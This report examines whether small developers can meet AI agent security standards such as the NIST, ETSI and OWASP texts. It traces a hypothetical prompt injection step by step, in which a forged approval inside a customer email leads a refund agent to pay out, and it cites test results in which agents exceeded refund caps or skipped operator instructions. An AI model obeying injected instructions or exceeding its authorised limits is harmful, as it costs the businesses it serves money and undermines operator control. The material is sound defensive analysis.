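# Whether small developers can meet AI agent security standards, and what tools and guidance would help them

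## What small developers build and what securing an agent involves

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as sending email or running code, to achieve a goal. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's text, whereas an agent's text triggers actions such as a database query, a file edit or a payment. Individuals and very small teams now build agents on rented models and connect them to private data and to other companies' systems. Most security standards, however, are written for organisations with security staff, auditors and a budget. Whether a small developer can meet them depends first on how an agent works and where it fails.

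### How an agent works

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that receives a goal from a person, splits it into sub-tasks, acts by calling tools, observes the results and revises its plan, repeating this loop until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. The definition also says that a person checks in far less often than the agent acts. A tool is a function the agent can call to read data or act on another system.

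An agent's model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a request that names the function and fills in the values. Software called the harness parses the request, runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lists the loop, the tools, the guardrails and the management of the model's input as parts of the harness. The harness often also holds the credentials, which are the keys and tokens that an email host or payment service checks before it accepts a request. A developer can write each tool by hand or connect an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through a common connection standard called the Model Context Protocol.

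On every turn, the model's input combines text by different authors. The developer wrote the standing instructions, or system prompt, and the user wrote the request. The rest came back from tools, and strangers may have written it.

In a hypothetical example, one person with no employees sells a support agent to small online shops. The agent reads a shop's customer email, looks up orders and issues refunds through the shop's payment service. Its system prompt contains the returns policy, which is to give refunds within 30 days of delivery and leave anything else to the shop's owner. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses a similar example of a human support worker who can give out refunds and gift cards, and whom some customers will certainly try to mislead.

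### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text is in a document, email or web page that the agent reads. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into producing something embarrassing. He warns that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as irrelevant to them.

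Unlike prompt injection, SQL injection has a real fix, as David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A parameterised query specifies in advance which part is the command, so the database engine can never run the rest as a command. A language model has no such division and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) explains that instructions, user messages, retrieved pages and the model's own reasoning reach the model as one continuous stream, divided only by markers called role tags.

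Developers often wrap outside text in delimiters and warn the model not to obey it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes this as good practice that does not create a hard boundary. David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI has called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

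An agent can also mistake its operator's instructions for an injection. In a transcript in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a support agent with a $500 refund limit correctly passed an $899 request to a human administrator, but it skipped its operator's customer-retention script because it mistook the script for an injection.

Some attacks contain no tell-tale instruction. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, describe an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether that is true. They argue informally that no fixed rule can stop every such attack, because an attacker can always make a claim that would justify the payment if it were true, and an agent that cannot check the claim cannot tell whether it is. Rejecting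 all such claims would mean rejecting the honest ones too.

The argument depends on there being no check, but a refund agent could consult a list of approvals that only the shop's owner can edit. If the owner approved a refund by phone and forgot to enter it, the customer would have to wait, though a late refund probably costs a shop less than an unapproved one.

### The three dangerous capabilities

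An injected instruction can do harm only through actions the agent is able to take. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into collecting private data and sending it out.

A refund agent can lose money by issuing a wrongful refund without leaking any data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on Willison's idea, fits this example better because it widens two of the three capabilities. Access to private data becomes access to private data or sensitive systems, and communicating outside becomes communicating outside or changing state, which means altering something in another system.

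Meta's rule is that an agent should have at most two of the three in one session. An agent that needs all three should not run without human approval or some other reliable check. The refund agent needs all three. Removing untrusted content would mean reading mail only from trusted senders, but a support desk has to read mail from strangers. Without the order records, the agent couldn't confirm a purchase. The remaining option is to let the agent prepare a refund and have a person or a separate system release it. Meta acknowledges that people confirm approval prompts blindly, and that its rule does not cover an agent's ordinary mistakes.

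David C relays a stricter rule of thumb, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose text it processes. Under this rule, an agent that has read a customer's email could not grant a refund, because the customer can only ask for one.

### From one email to a wrongful refund

Suppose a customer received a $180 coffee grinder 70 days ago and wants a refund without returning it. The customer emails an ordinary complaint but inserts a paragraph made to look like a notice from the shop's management, saying that the owner has approved this refund as an exception and that the assistant should issue it without further review.

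1. The harness fetches the email and adds its text to the model's input, after the system prompt.
2. The model writes a request to look up the order. The result confirms that the customer bought and paid for a grinder.
3. The input now contains a 30-day rule and a supposed exception to it. The model follows the exception and writes a refund request for $180.
4. The harness runs the refund tool with the shop's credential. The payment service finds a valid key and pays.
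5. The model writes a friendly confirmation. The log shows an email, a lookup and a refund, like dozens of others.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports nearly this result in a test environment. Researchers planted false manager approvals in a shop's case notes and order records, and a support agent issued a store credit above its $100 cap. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 refused, so a good model may stop the grinder refund at the third step. The planted order records also show that a list of approvals offers no protection if customers' own notes can end up in it.

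A filter could screen the email before it reaches the model. David C advises against blocking known phrases, because attackers can keep rewording them. OpenAI says classifiers usually miss more developed attacks, because catching them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

A stronger place for a check is between the model's request and the payment. Ordinary code there can check the delivery date, compare the amount with a ceiling and block a second refund on the same order. The code doesn't take the email as input, so the email's wording can't affect the result. The date check alone would have stopped the grinder refund. OpenAI recommends the same approach in its example of a hypothetical support worker, whose systems limit how much any one customer can get. One person can write such a check without a security department.

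Requests that fail the check can go to the shop's owner for approval, but approval has a weakness too. While testing a coding assistant at IBM Research, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) found that text can reach the model even when it is invisible to the person approving (*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*). It would be better for a refund approval screen to show the order record and the rule the request breaks, rather than the agent's own summary.

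Limiting an agent's credentials can also stop an attack. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. Here, that is a key that can refund past payments but cannot send money anywhere else, if the payment service offers one. It also matters when permissions are checked. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies in five countries, describes a support-ticket agent that relies on permissions granted at start-up. Without using a malicious email, an attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, uses the outdated permissions to reach account functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions at every call would make this attack harder.

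David C suggests logging the model's full input and output and every tool call, because attackers usually need practice and their failed calls may appear in the logs before an attack succeeds. Someone has to check the logs, though, and a developer working alone can't do that around the clock.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) has a useful measure called the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential thing an agent can do before another independent decision intervenes. If the refund agent is limited to five refunds a day of up to $200 each, its maximum completed effect is $1,000 in refunds a day. Without those limits, it could refund every recent sale that the payment service will still reverse. An agent that can't issue refunds can still cause harm through what it tells customers. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes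 a support task in which the customer demands far more than the agent may offer, and promising it would be a wrong reply.

### Developer, deployer and model provider

The developer builds the refund agent, the deployer puts it into use, and the model provider trains and runs the model. Each can act at only some of those stopping points.

| Party | In the example | Can control | Cannot control |
|---|---|---|---|
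| Developer | The one-person seller | System prompt, tools, checks on refunds, default settings, what the log records | The model's training; which limits a shop later changes |
| Deployer | The online shop | Which accounts it connects, refund ceilings, who approves exceptions | The code inside the agent |
| Model provider | The company whose model the seller rents | The model's resistance to injection, the security of its own service | Which tools the agent has and what its credentials allow |

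The model provider's share of securing an agent is smaller than public discussion suggests. In an April 2026 article on trustworthy agents, Anthropic divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, and notes that attackers can exploit a well-trained model through any of the other three. In the example, those three belong to the seller or the shop.

Security duties depend on who hosts the agent. A shop that runs the agent on its own server controls the credentials and the environment, but a seller that runs it for forty shops holds forty sets of credentials and has to keep each shop's data separate. OpenAI makes whoever operates the platform responsible for isolating customers from one another and protecting stored credentials. It also says that whoever deployed the agent "remains responsible for the outcome". This is a model provider's view of who should be responsible, and courts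 may see it differently.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly address their design advice to developers, and their deployment and operation advice to vendors and operators. A person who builds, sells and hosts an agent alone fills all three roles, so every chapter applies to them.

### Three kinds of small developer

Small developers are individuals, open-source maintainers and teams of up to about ten people who build agents or agent tools without dedicated security or compliance staff. Their circumstances vary considerably.

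The solo seller has contracts with paying customers and holds other people's credentials. Nobody else reviews the code, but the seller knows which shops use the agent and can send all of them a fix.

An unpaid open-source maintainer who publishes an agent or an MCP server for anyone to use typically has no contract with the users and no list of who they are. The maintainer cannot, for example, cap the refunds an agent issues in a user's shop, but does control the documentation and the secure defaults, which are protective settings that stay on unless another developer turns them off.

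Maintainers also face risks when they use agents themselves. The coding assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested read bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A stranger with no right to change a project could plant instructions in a report, and the project's owner would unknowingly trigger them by tagging the report for the assistant. Willison describes an MCP server for GitHub that combined all three dangerous capabilities. It could read public reports, access private code and publish changes. An agent that runs code for a maintainer therefore needs a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach.

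Start-ups that sell to large firms face security demands from their buyers. OpenAI advises companies that connect agents to outside vendors to ask for threat models (written analyses of how an attack could proceed) and past security audits before taking a vendor on. A six-person start-up may have the same checks in its code as the solo seller but lose the sale because it cannot document them.

Little of the published guidance is written directly for any of the three. The six agencies wrote for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and OpenAI's enterprise guide is for chief information security officers. The explanation of how injection works still applies, because a model handles an email the same way whoever built the agent. Advice that assumes a developer has staff, such as live monitoring or regular outside reviews, applies much less well.

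### Laws, standards, guidelines and certifications

The demands on these developers also differ in how binding they are. A law applies whether or not the developer agrees to it, and a regulator or court can enforce it. A support agent can easily fall under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because customer email is full of personal data.

A voluntary standard is a set of requirements, published by a standards body, that a product can be checked against. David C ties his advice to one of these, a specification from the European body ETSI on baseline security for AI systems. A guideline offers advice but sets no requirements for a product to meet. The US National Security Agency, which co-wrote the six-agency guidance, used the language of guidelines when it "encouraged" organisations to adopt the measures.

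In certification, an outside assessor examines a product or an organisation and confirms that it meets a named standard. A developer can meet every requirement of a standard without being certified, but a customer whose purchasing rules require the certificate will still turn that developer away.

None of these labels is evidence that a measure works. Syed and colleagues cite laws and standards only for what they require, and policy documents only for a government's position. The labels can also change. A legislature can refer to a voluntary standard in a law, and a large customer can write one into a contract, which obliges the start-up to comply even though no statute requires it.

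## What the standards ask for, and of whom

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes several of the main voluntary texts on agent security. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what buyers require and what regulators expect.

### General catalogues and the missing agent overlays

NIST's broadest security text is Special Publication (SP) 800-53, a catalogue of more than a thousand controls and optional extensions to them. A control is a single safeguard, such as access logging. US federal agencies must use the catalogue, and many private organisations choose to. Each organisation applies only part of it, starting from a baseline, a minimum set of controls for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems. It then adjusts that set to its own situation, which NIST calls tailoring.

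An overlay is a set of controls already tailored to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can include controls selected from the catalogue, changes to them for unusual risks, guidance for implementers, and values that the catalogue leaves open. MeriTalk reported that in August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for five uses of AI: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The single-agent overlay would suit the seller of the refund agent best.

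NIST has not published a draft of either agent overlay. In early December 2026, the project's home page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, had only an annotated outline for predictive AI, from January. The most recent change was to the project's name, after an executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". In US government documents after that date, "SI agent" means AI agent.

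NIST finalized a companion text, SP 800-218A, in 2024. It adapts NIST's advice on secure software development to generative AI. According to NIST, it identifies the parts of a model that are critical for security and good practices for securing them. It is meant for companies that produce models, companies that build systems on those models, and buyers. The refund seller is in the second group. It never holds the training data or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so the advice on protecting those is for the model provider.

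ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation runs its AI work. It covers organisations of any size, and an outside body can certify them against it. The organisation must assess its risks, hold internal audits with impartial auditors and have its management review the results. One person can write the policy and assess the risks but cannot audit their own work impartially. The certificate is only indirect evidence about the product, since an organisation can have orderly routines and still sell an agent with a weak refund check.

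### The European baseline

The ETSI baseline that David C ties his prompt injection advice to is now a full European Standard, EN 304 223. It grew out of a UK government code of practice and earlier guidelines from the British and American cyber agencies, as techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* explains. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standard of their own.

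ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) addresses everyone in the AI supply chain. Its scope leaves out academics who build systems only for research, but small firms get no exemption. The standard has 13 principles in five phases:

- Secure design covers awareness of threats, designing for security, managing risks and keeping humans responsible.
- Secure development covers tracking assets, protecting infrastructure, checking suppliers, documenting data, models and prompts, and testing.
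- Secure deployment covers communication with users and other affected people.
- Secure maintenance covers updates and monitoring of the system's behaviour.
- Secure end of life covers disposal of data and models.

Several of these tasks are small for the refund seller. Documenting prompts could mean keeping a dated copy of every version of the system prompt. Disposal would include deleting a shop's order data and cancelling its payment key when the shop leaves.

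But the principles contain many separate duties. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* counted 72 trackable items in the specification that preceded the standard. AI News describes some of the harder duties in the new standard. Developers have to supply cryptographic hashes (short codes that reveal whether a file has changed) for model components. Operators need recovery plans specifically for attacks on AI, and if they use a poorly documented model or component, they have to justify the choice and record the risks.

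ETSI names the parties mainly responsible for each principle and accepts that one party can hold several roles, as the refund seller does. A maintainer who only publishes code avoids many of the operator's duties.

A notice at the front of the ETSI standard says it is directed "solely to professionals" with enough experience to interpret it. The notice is there to limit ETSI's liability, so it is poor evidence that ETSI meant to exclude beginners, but it does make readers responsible for interpreting the text. ETSI has also produced a guide with implementation examples, and a specification for assessing whether a system conforms to the standard.

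### Documents written about agents

The most accessible text for a small developer is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of risks that OWASP published on 9 December 2025. OWASP is a non-profit community best known for its list of common flaws in web applications. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors and addresses the list to "builders, defenders, and decision-makers". According to the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), OWASP had already warned about "excessive agency" in AI applications and decided that agents needed deeper treatment.

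Six of the ten entries appear under these names in FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, part of a governance framework from an open-source foundation for the finance industry:

- Agent goal hijack is what happened in the coffee grinder case.
- Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities include a malicious or careless MCP server written by somebody else.
- Unexpected code execution matters most for coding assistants.
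- Memory and context poisoning covers false information that stays in the agent's records, such as a forged approval in a customer's case notes.
- Insecure inter-agent communication arises when agents accept each other's messages without checking them.
- Human-agent trust exploitation could occur when a shop's owner approves a refund because the agent's summary is persuasive.

The other four are tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, cascading failures and rogue agents. The refund agent works alone and doesn't run code it generates, so its seller can give unexpected code execution and inter-agent communication the lowest priority.

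The 2026 list also introduces a principle called least agency, which Aikido, a security vendor, explains as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than least privilege. A refund key with narrow permissions satisfies least privilege, but a developer applying least agency would also ask whether the agent should decide on late refunds at all. OWASP describes risks and remedies but doesn't set pass marks, so the list offers little basis for certifying compliance to a buyer who wants proof.

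NIST's work on agent identity is more technical and further from completion. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The project would show how to identify an agent, grant it rights, link its actions to the person it acts for, and log what it does. The established standards under consideration include OAuth, which lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Much of the paper consists of questions, including how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions.

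Booth and colleagues limit the project to enterprise uses, where an organisation can control both the agents and the systems they reach. They say later rounds could cover public-facing agents or individuals' own agents. The refund agent fits the first round badly because it runs in other people's shops and reads mail from strangers. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. By November 2026, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* offered a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. The centre was still collecting feedback and had not published the project's planned practice guide.

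NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the concept paper's co-writers, is more immediately useful. They warn against giving agents a person's own login, and against long-lived keys, which people often leave in configuration files and logs and which work for anyone who obtains them. They recommend short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, and sandboxes for agents that run on a local machine. Like Meta, they worry about people approving requests blindly, and they attribute this to agents asking too often. They concede that in consumer products, the secure option will also have to be the easy one.

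In November 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft of SP 2400-102, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and ways to limit them. The draft focuses on agents and includes a new index of attacks against them. Its intended audience includes individuals as well as groups who design, develop or deploy AI, which is unusually broad for a NIST text. Comments closed on 18 December. The draft can help a developer name a threat or search for research on it, but it does not replace the later standards and practice guides it is meant to inform.

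### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents exceed what their operators authorised. NIST's contribution came from its centre for AI standards, formerly CAISI and now CAISSI. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) arranges the practices in five stages, from preparation to reporting. With details from a summary in the National Law Review, they are as follows:

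1. Design technical controls, including least privilege, a strict list of permitted network destinations and a quick way to stop an agent.
2. Prepare the organisation with severity scores, drills, a channel for outside reports and independent external auditors. Start or resume a run only when leadership is satisfied with the risk.
3. Monitor the model, the harness, the host machine and the network for unexpected activity.
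4. Test the monitors and keep agents from interfering with them.
5. Preserve evidence, including tamper-resistant logs and rejected tool calls.
6. Shut down the affected agent, pause similar ones and revoke any credentials it reached.
7. Rebuild from a trusted copy and check that the new controls would have caught the incident.
8. Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised.
9. Report to government what the law requires, then share further details voluntarily.
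10. Publish information where appropriate.

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but they add that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. CISA was more specific, referring to "cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards" in a statement quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A shop's AI assistant that runs on a rented, publicly available model is very different from those agents.

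The definition of an incident also excludes prompt injection, the main threat to the refund agent. An "SI control incident" requires significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed, and the agencies count prompt injection as an instruction. If the agent refunded $180 for the grinder on its own initiative, against the shop's policy, the refund could count as a control incident, because the agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples. It would not count if the customer's planted paragraph caused it. The exclusion makes sense for a laboratory studying its own model's behaviour, but a seller who planned only around these practices would neglect the more likely case.

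An executive at Mitiga, which sells security services, makes a related complaint in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*: the monitoring practice omits identity, meaning the tokens and access grants a deployed agent uses to act. He has a commercial interest in the point, but it holds for the refund agent. The agent cannot edit the payment service's list of refunds, and the seller can compare that list with the agent's log without building anything new.

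Guidance for ordinary deployers may follow. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update its general incident-response guide to cover AI and autonomous agents, but has set no deadlines.

### Fourteen controls applied to the refund agent

One person can meet many of the individual controls in these texts, whatever audience the texts were written for. The table sorts fourteen of these controls by what a developer needs to meet them. A design choice is something one person can build or configure. A service is something a developer can buy from an outside firm. A shared duty depends on a second person who has the knowledge, authority or free time to act. The last column uses the earlier example of the refund for the $180 grinder, 40 days past the shop's limit.

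The sorting is this report's own. The sample favours controls relevant to the refund agent, so the group sizes don't indicate how the controls in a whole standard would divide.

| Group | Control | Source | For the refund agent | Would it stop the $180 refund? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design choice | Least privilege | NIST, NSA and CISA | A key that can only refund past payments | No, the key allows this refund |
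| Design choice | List of permitted network destinations | NIST, NSA and CISA | The harness reaches only the mail host, shop, payment service and model provider | No |
| Design choice | Clear task scope in the instructions | NIST, NSA and CISA | The returns policy in the system prompt | Not reliably, since the email competes with it |
| Design choice | Least agency | Aikido, on OWASP | Code blocks refunds after 30 days and sends exceptions to the owner | Yes, unless the owner approves it |
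| Design choice | Quick way to stop the agent | NIST, NSA and CISA | One switch disables refunds in every shop | No, but it prevents repeats |
| Design choice | Written reasons for using poorly documented components | AI News, on ETSI | A dated note on why the seller trusts an outside MCP server | No |
| Service | Tamper-resistant logs | National Law Review, on the October practices | A hosted log store that the agent cannot edit | No, but the log shows how it happened |
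| Service | Short-lived, narrow credentials | NIST | An identity service issues separate tokens for each shop | No |
| Service | Single-use infrastructure | NIST, NSA and CISA | A rented sandbox that the host deletes after each case | No |
| Service | Adversarial testing before launch | NIST, NSA and CISA | A hired tester sends false approvals | Only if the tester tries this attack and the seller fixes the flaw |
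| Shared duty | Separation of duties | SP 800-53 | A second person approves changes to the refund code | Only if that person notices a missing date check |
| Shared duty | Incident responders on call | SP 800-53, applied to a service that runs day and night | Someone can act while the seller sleeps | No, but they can limit further losses |
| Shared duty | Leadership acceptance of risk | The Vanguard USA, on the October practices | Someone other than the builder decides whether to launch | Only if that person asks about late refunds |
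| Shared duty | Impartial internal audit | ISO/IEC 42001 | Someone else checks that the seller follows the written procedures | Unlikely |

Of the fourteen, only the date check would reliably have stopped this refund. Other rows would be more useful against other attacks. Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a stolen key. A list of permitted destinations would block an agent from uploading customer records to an attacker's website, although the agent could still put them in an email reply.

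Services and shared duties overlap. A solo seller can hire an outside auditor as the second person for one independent review before launch, but buying a review of every later change is much less practical. A monitoring vendor can send an alert at three in the morning, but the seller still has to wake up and decide what to do. A firm that also made that decision would need each shop's advance permission to switch off its refunds.

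A seller working alone can easily meet the requirement for leadership sign-off, at least formally, by writing a risk assessment and approving it. Writing it may expose a gap, but nobody without a stake in the launch has looked at the agent. The paperwork need not be extensive, since one assessment can cover several runs, according to the National Law Review.

The last group shrinks quickly once a second person joins. In a six-person start-up, one programmer can approve another's changes, and a founder who wrote none of the code can decide on the launch. Night cover remains hard because six people who are also building the product cannot keep sharing it indefinitely. A solo seller can sometimes recruit the customer as the second person. The shop's owner, for example, can approve unusual refunds but cannot help review code. An open-source maintainer may find a reviewer among other contributors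 but cannot make a volunteer answer at night.

### Whether tailoring solves the problem

A defender of the standards could reply that nobody asks a one-person business to run a security department. SP 800-53 lets an organisation remove controls that do not fit, and the October practices are all voluntary. On this view, it is a misunderstanding to treat the last group in the table as required, because the seller can tailor those duties away.

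The low-impact baseline of SP 800-53 partly supports the reply. It omits separation of duties and independent assessors, which are required only from moderate impact up. But it also omits least privilege, which an agent that reads strangers' email badly needs. A seller who applied only this baseline would be following the catalogue correctly but would miss one of its most useful controls. To notice the omission, or to judge whether a tool that handles other people's money belongs at low impact, the seller would need some knowledge of how agents fail.

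Filling in the open values is even harder. SP 800-53 requires an organisation to keep its audit records but lets the organisation choose how long. Thirty days might seem generous to a seller who pays for storage. TechRadar's article cites an incident, disclosed by Anthropic, in which a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and it went undetected for 72 days. With a 30-day limit, the relevant log would have been deleted six weeks before the tip was detected.

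Some tailoring requires only knowledge of the product. The refund seller can set aside OWASP's entry on communication between agents because there is only one agent. Other decisions, such as how long to keep a log or which control can safely replace a second reviewer, require knowledge of attacks. The defender is right about the first kind of decision, but the second requires expertise that small developers lack. In describing its overlays, NIST assumes that organisations already use SP 800-53 and have "institutional processes" to plan controls and assess whether they work.

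An overlay is meant to supply that expertise once for many users. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as "fully-specified sets" of controls and guidance, so users would start with most of the choices already made. A single-agent overlay might still be too long for one person, but it would show which controls NIST's specialists consider essential for an agent and what values they would choose.

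Other bodies have done parts of this work. In April 2026, the Center for Internet Security (CIS) released companion guides that adapt its list of controls to language models, agents and MCP, with prioritised recommendations. It wrote them with two security vendors for enterprise security and IT teams. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each security outcome in NIST's general framework, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. A ranking like this helps a developer with little time decide where to begin, but it doesn't show how to carry out each item or whether one person could do so alone.

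## Costs, legal duties and the dispute over small developers

### Developer size in the 2026 filings

In January 2026 NIST asked the public how to make AI agents secure. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covered agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, as the refund agent does when it pays a customer. NIST (2026) said in its announcement that the answers would inform voluntary guidelines.

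None of NIST's questions concerned the size of the developer. In two of them, NIST asked how threats and safeguards vary with the model, tools, deployment or use, but not with who built the agent. The question closest to the issue was about obstacles to adopting existing guidelines. NIST did mark nine questions as priorities for people with little time.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than 930 organisations and individuals commented. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026), a review for the Washington think tank Technology Policy Institute, counts over 80 substantive comments. The filers it lists are mostly large companies, security vendors, trade associations and research groups. The docket probably underrepresents small developers, whose costs are in dispute, because a solo developer has little reason to spend days on a federal filing.

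In NIST's report AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new threats and that security worries are holding back adoption. Commenters also agreed that established security practices still matter but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help people share information and promote standards. The abstract gives no breakdown by developer size.

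According to Wallsten and Lam, only one filer directly raised the effect of standards on small developers. ACT (2026), a trade association for small and medium-sized software companies, argued that its members are willing to manage risk but face "uncertainty, fragmentation, and high fixed costs". The refund seller has all three problems. Nobody has told it how much security is enough for a tool that pays refunds, several overlapping texts contain different lists, and an audit costs about the same whether the agent serves four shops or forty.

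ACT added that programmes often exclude small firms without an explicit rule, because they are designed for firms with "hyperscale capacity" (the resources of the largest cloud companies) or a large administrative staff. It asked NIST for templates, a baseline that most developers could meet, stricter expectations only for riskier uses, and a short set of questions for assessing an agent. It also asked NIST not to make developers reveal trade secrets to take part.

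The filing contains no survey of members and no cost figures. Its evidence that programmes shut out small firms is a Reuters report on cybersecurity rules for US defence suppliers. ACT is also an imperfect representative of one-person businesses, since its members include medium-sized companies, and Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of its funding. The argument about fixed costs doesn't depend on who makes it, but the filing does not establish how many developers those costs affect.

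Open-source maintainers are harder to find in the docket. Hugging Face, whose website hosts openly available models, answered questions on all five of NIST's topics. Wallsten and Lam list its filing but do not describe its proposals. Their finding about ACT implies that Hugging Face did not directly raise how standards would affect small developers' ability to compete. It could still have proposed measures that would help maintainers without mentioning developer size.

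### Whether standards favour large firms

Wallsten and Lam accept that compliance costs fall harder on small firms, but they doubt that this is a major problem at present. They point to the variety of companies that filed, including model providers, cloud platforms, identity vendors and sandbox makers. They argue that no layer of the industry is concentrated enough for one firm to write the rules in its own favour.

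This addresses a different complaint from ACT's. A varied industry makes it harder for one company to capture a standard, but it doesn't make an audit cheaper. Fifty companies with competing products could agree on a standard that they can all afford but a one-person business cannot. The variety could even make the standard longer if each company adds the safeguard it sells.

Wallsten and Lam themselves worry about the choice of a technical design, and their main example is agent identity. Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy and others want each agent to have its own verifiable identity with permissions attached, and several filers are promoting their own designs. If NIST chooses one, every other firm will have to build to it, and the firm behind it will gain a lasting advantage. Wallsten and Lam see the same risk in certification schemes and in any compulsory layer of enforcement. The risk could also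 arise with isolation. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, recommended virtual machines over containers, a lighter form of isolation in which programs share the core of the operating system. The security argument is sound, but a standard that required virtual machines for every agent would also impose them on a developer whose agent runs no code.

A common identity design could also help small developers. Without one, the refund seller may have to support a different scheme for each payment service and shop platform, which is the fragmentation ACT complains about. A common design would save the seller work if anyone could implement it with free software, but it would add another fixed cost if it required a paid credential from one of a few issuers.

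Most filers wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of writing a new one. ACT agreed, because a separate framework would give small developers another document to read. But an extension saves little work for a developer who has never used the original, so ACT also asked NIST to translate the existing concepts into something easier to adopt.

Trade associations broadly favoured voluntary, flexible guidance. CCIA (2026), whose members include some of the largest technology companies, warned that overly prescriptive or blanket rules could hold back useful agents without meaningfully improving security. But flexible guidance, like tailoring, depends on expertise that small developers lack. A short list of exact settings may serve them better, even if some turn out stricter than necessary. ACT's request for voluntary guidance is therefore in some tension with its complaint about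 uncertainty. The templates it asked for are a reasonable way to reduce uncertainty while keeping the guidance voluntary.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

NIST can't fine a developer for ignoring its guidelines, but Wallsten and Lam observe that voluntary frameworks "rarely stay voluntary in effect". They say federal purchasing, negligence claims and insurance could make a NIST standard binding in practice.

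Purchasing is the most direct route, because a buyer can write the standard into a contract. Pillsbury advised financial institutions to help shape the agent standards before supervisors start acting on them. A start-up selling to a bank would face that pressure indirectly, because the supervisor questions the bank and the bank then questions its vendors.

Customers usually send those questions in a security questionnaire. They may ask whether a second person reviews code changes, whether an outside firm has tested the product and how soon the vendor reports an incident. A solo seller who answers "no" breaks no law but may lose the sale. A false "yes" is riskier, because the customer can later sue over it. Contracts may soon become more demanding. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, a NIST workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants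 identified a need for stronger terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities.

In a negligence claim, the injured party has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. A court can compare the developer's conduct with a published standard. In the coffee grinder case, if a widely used standard recommended checking refunds in ordinary code and the seller left the check out, a lawyer could use that omission against the seller. The lack of an ISO certificate would matter much less, because a certificate would probably not have stopped the payment.

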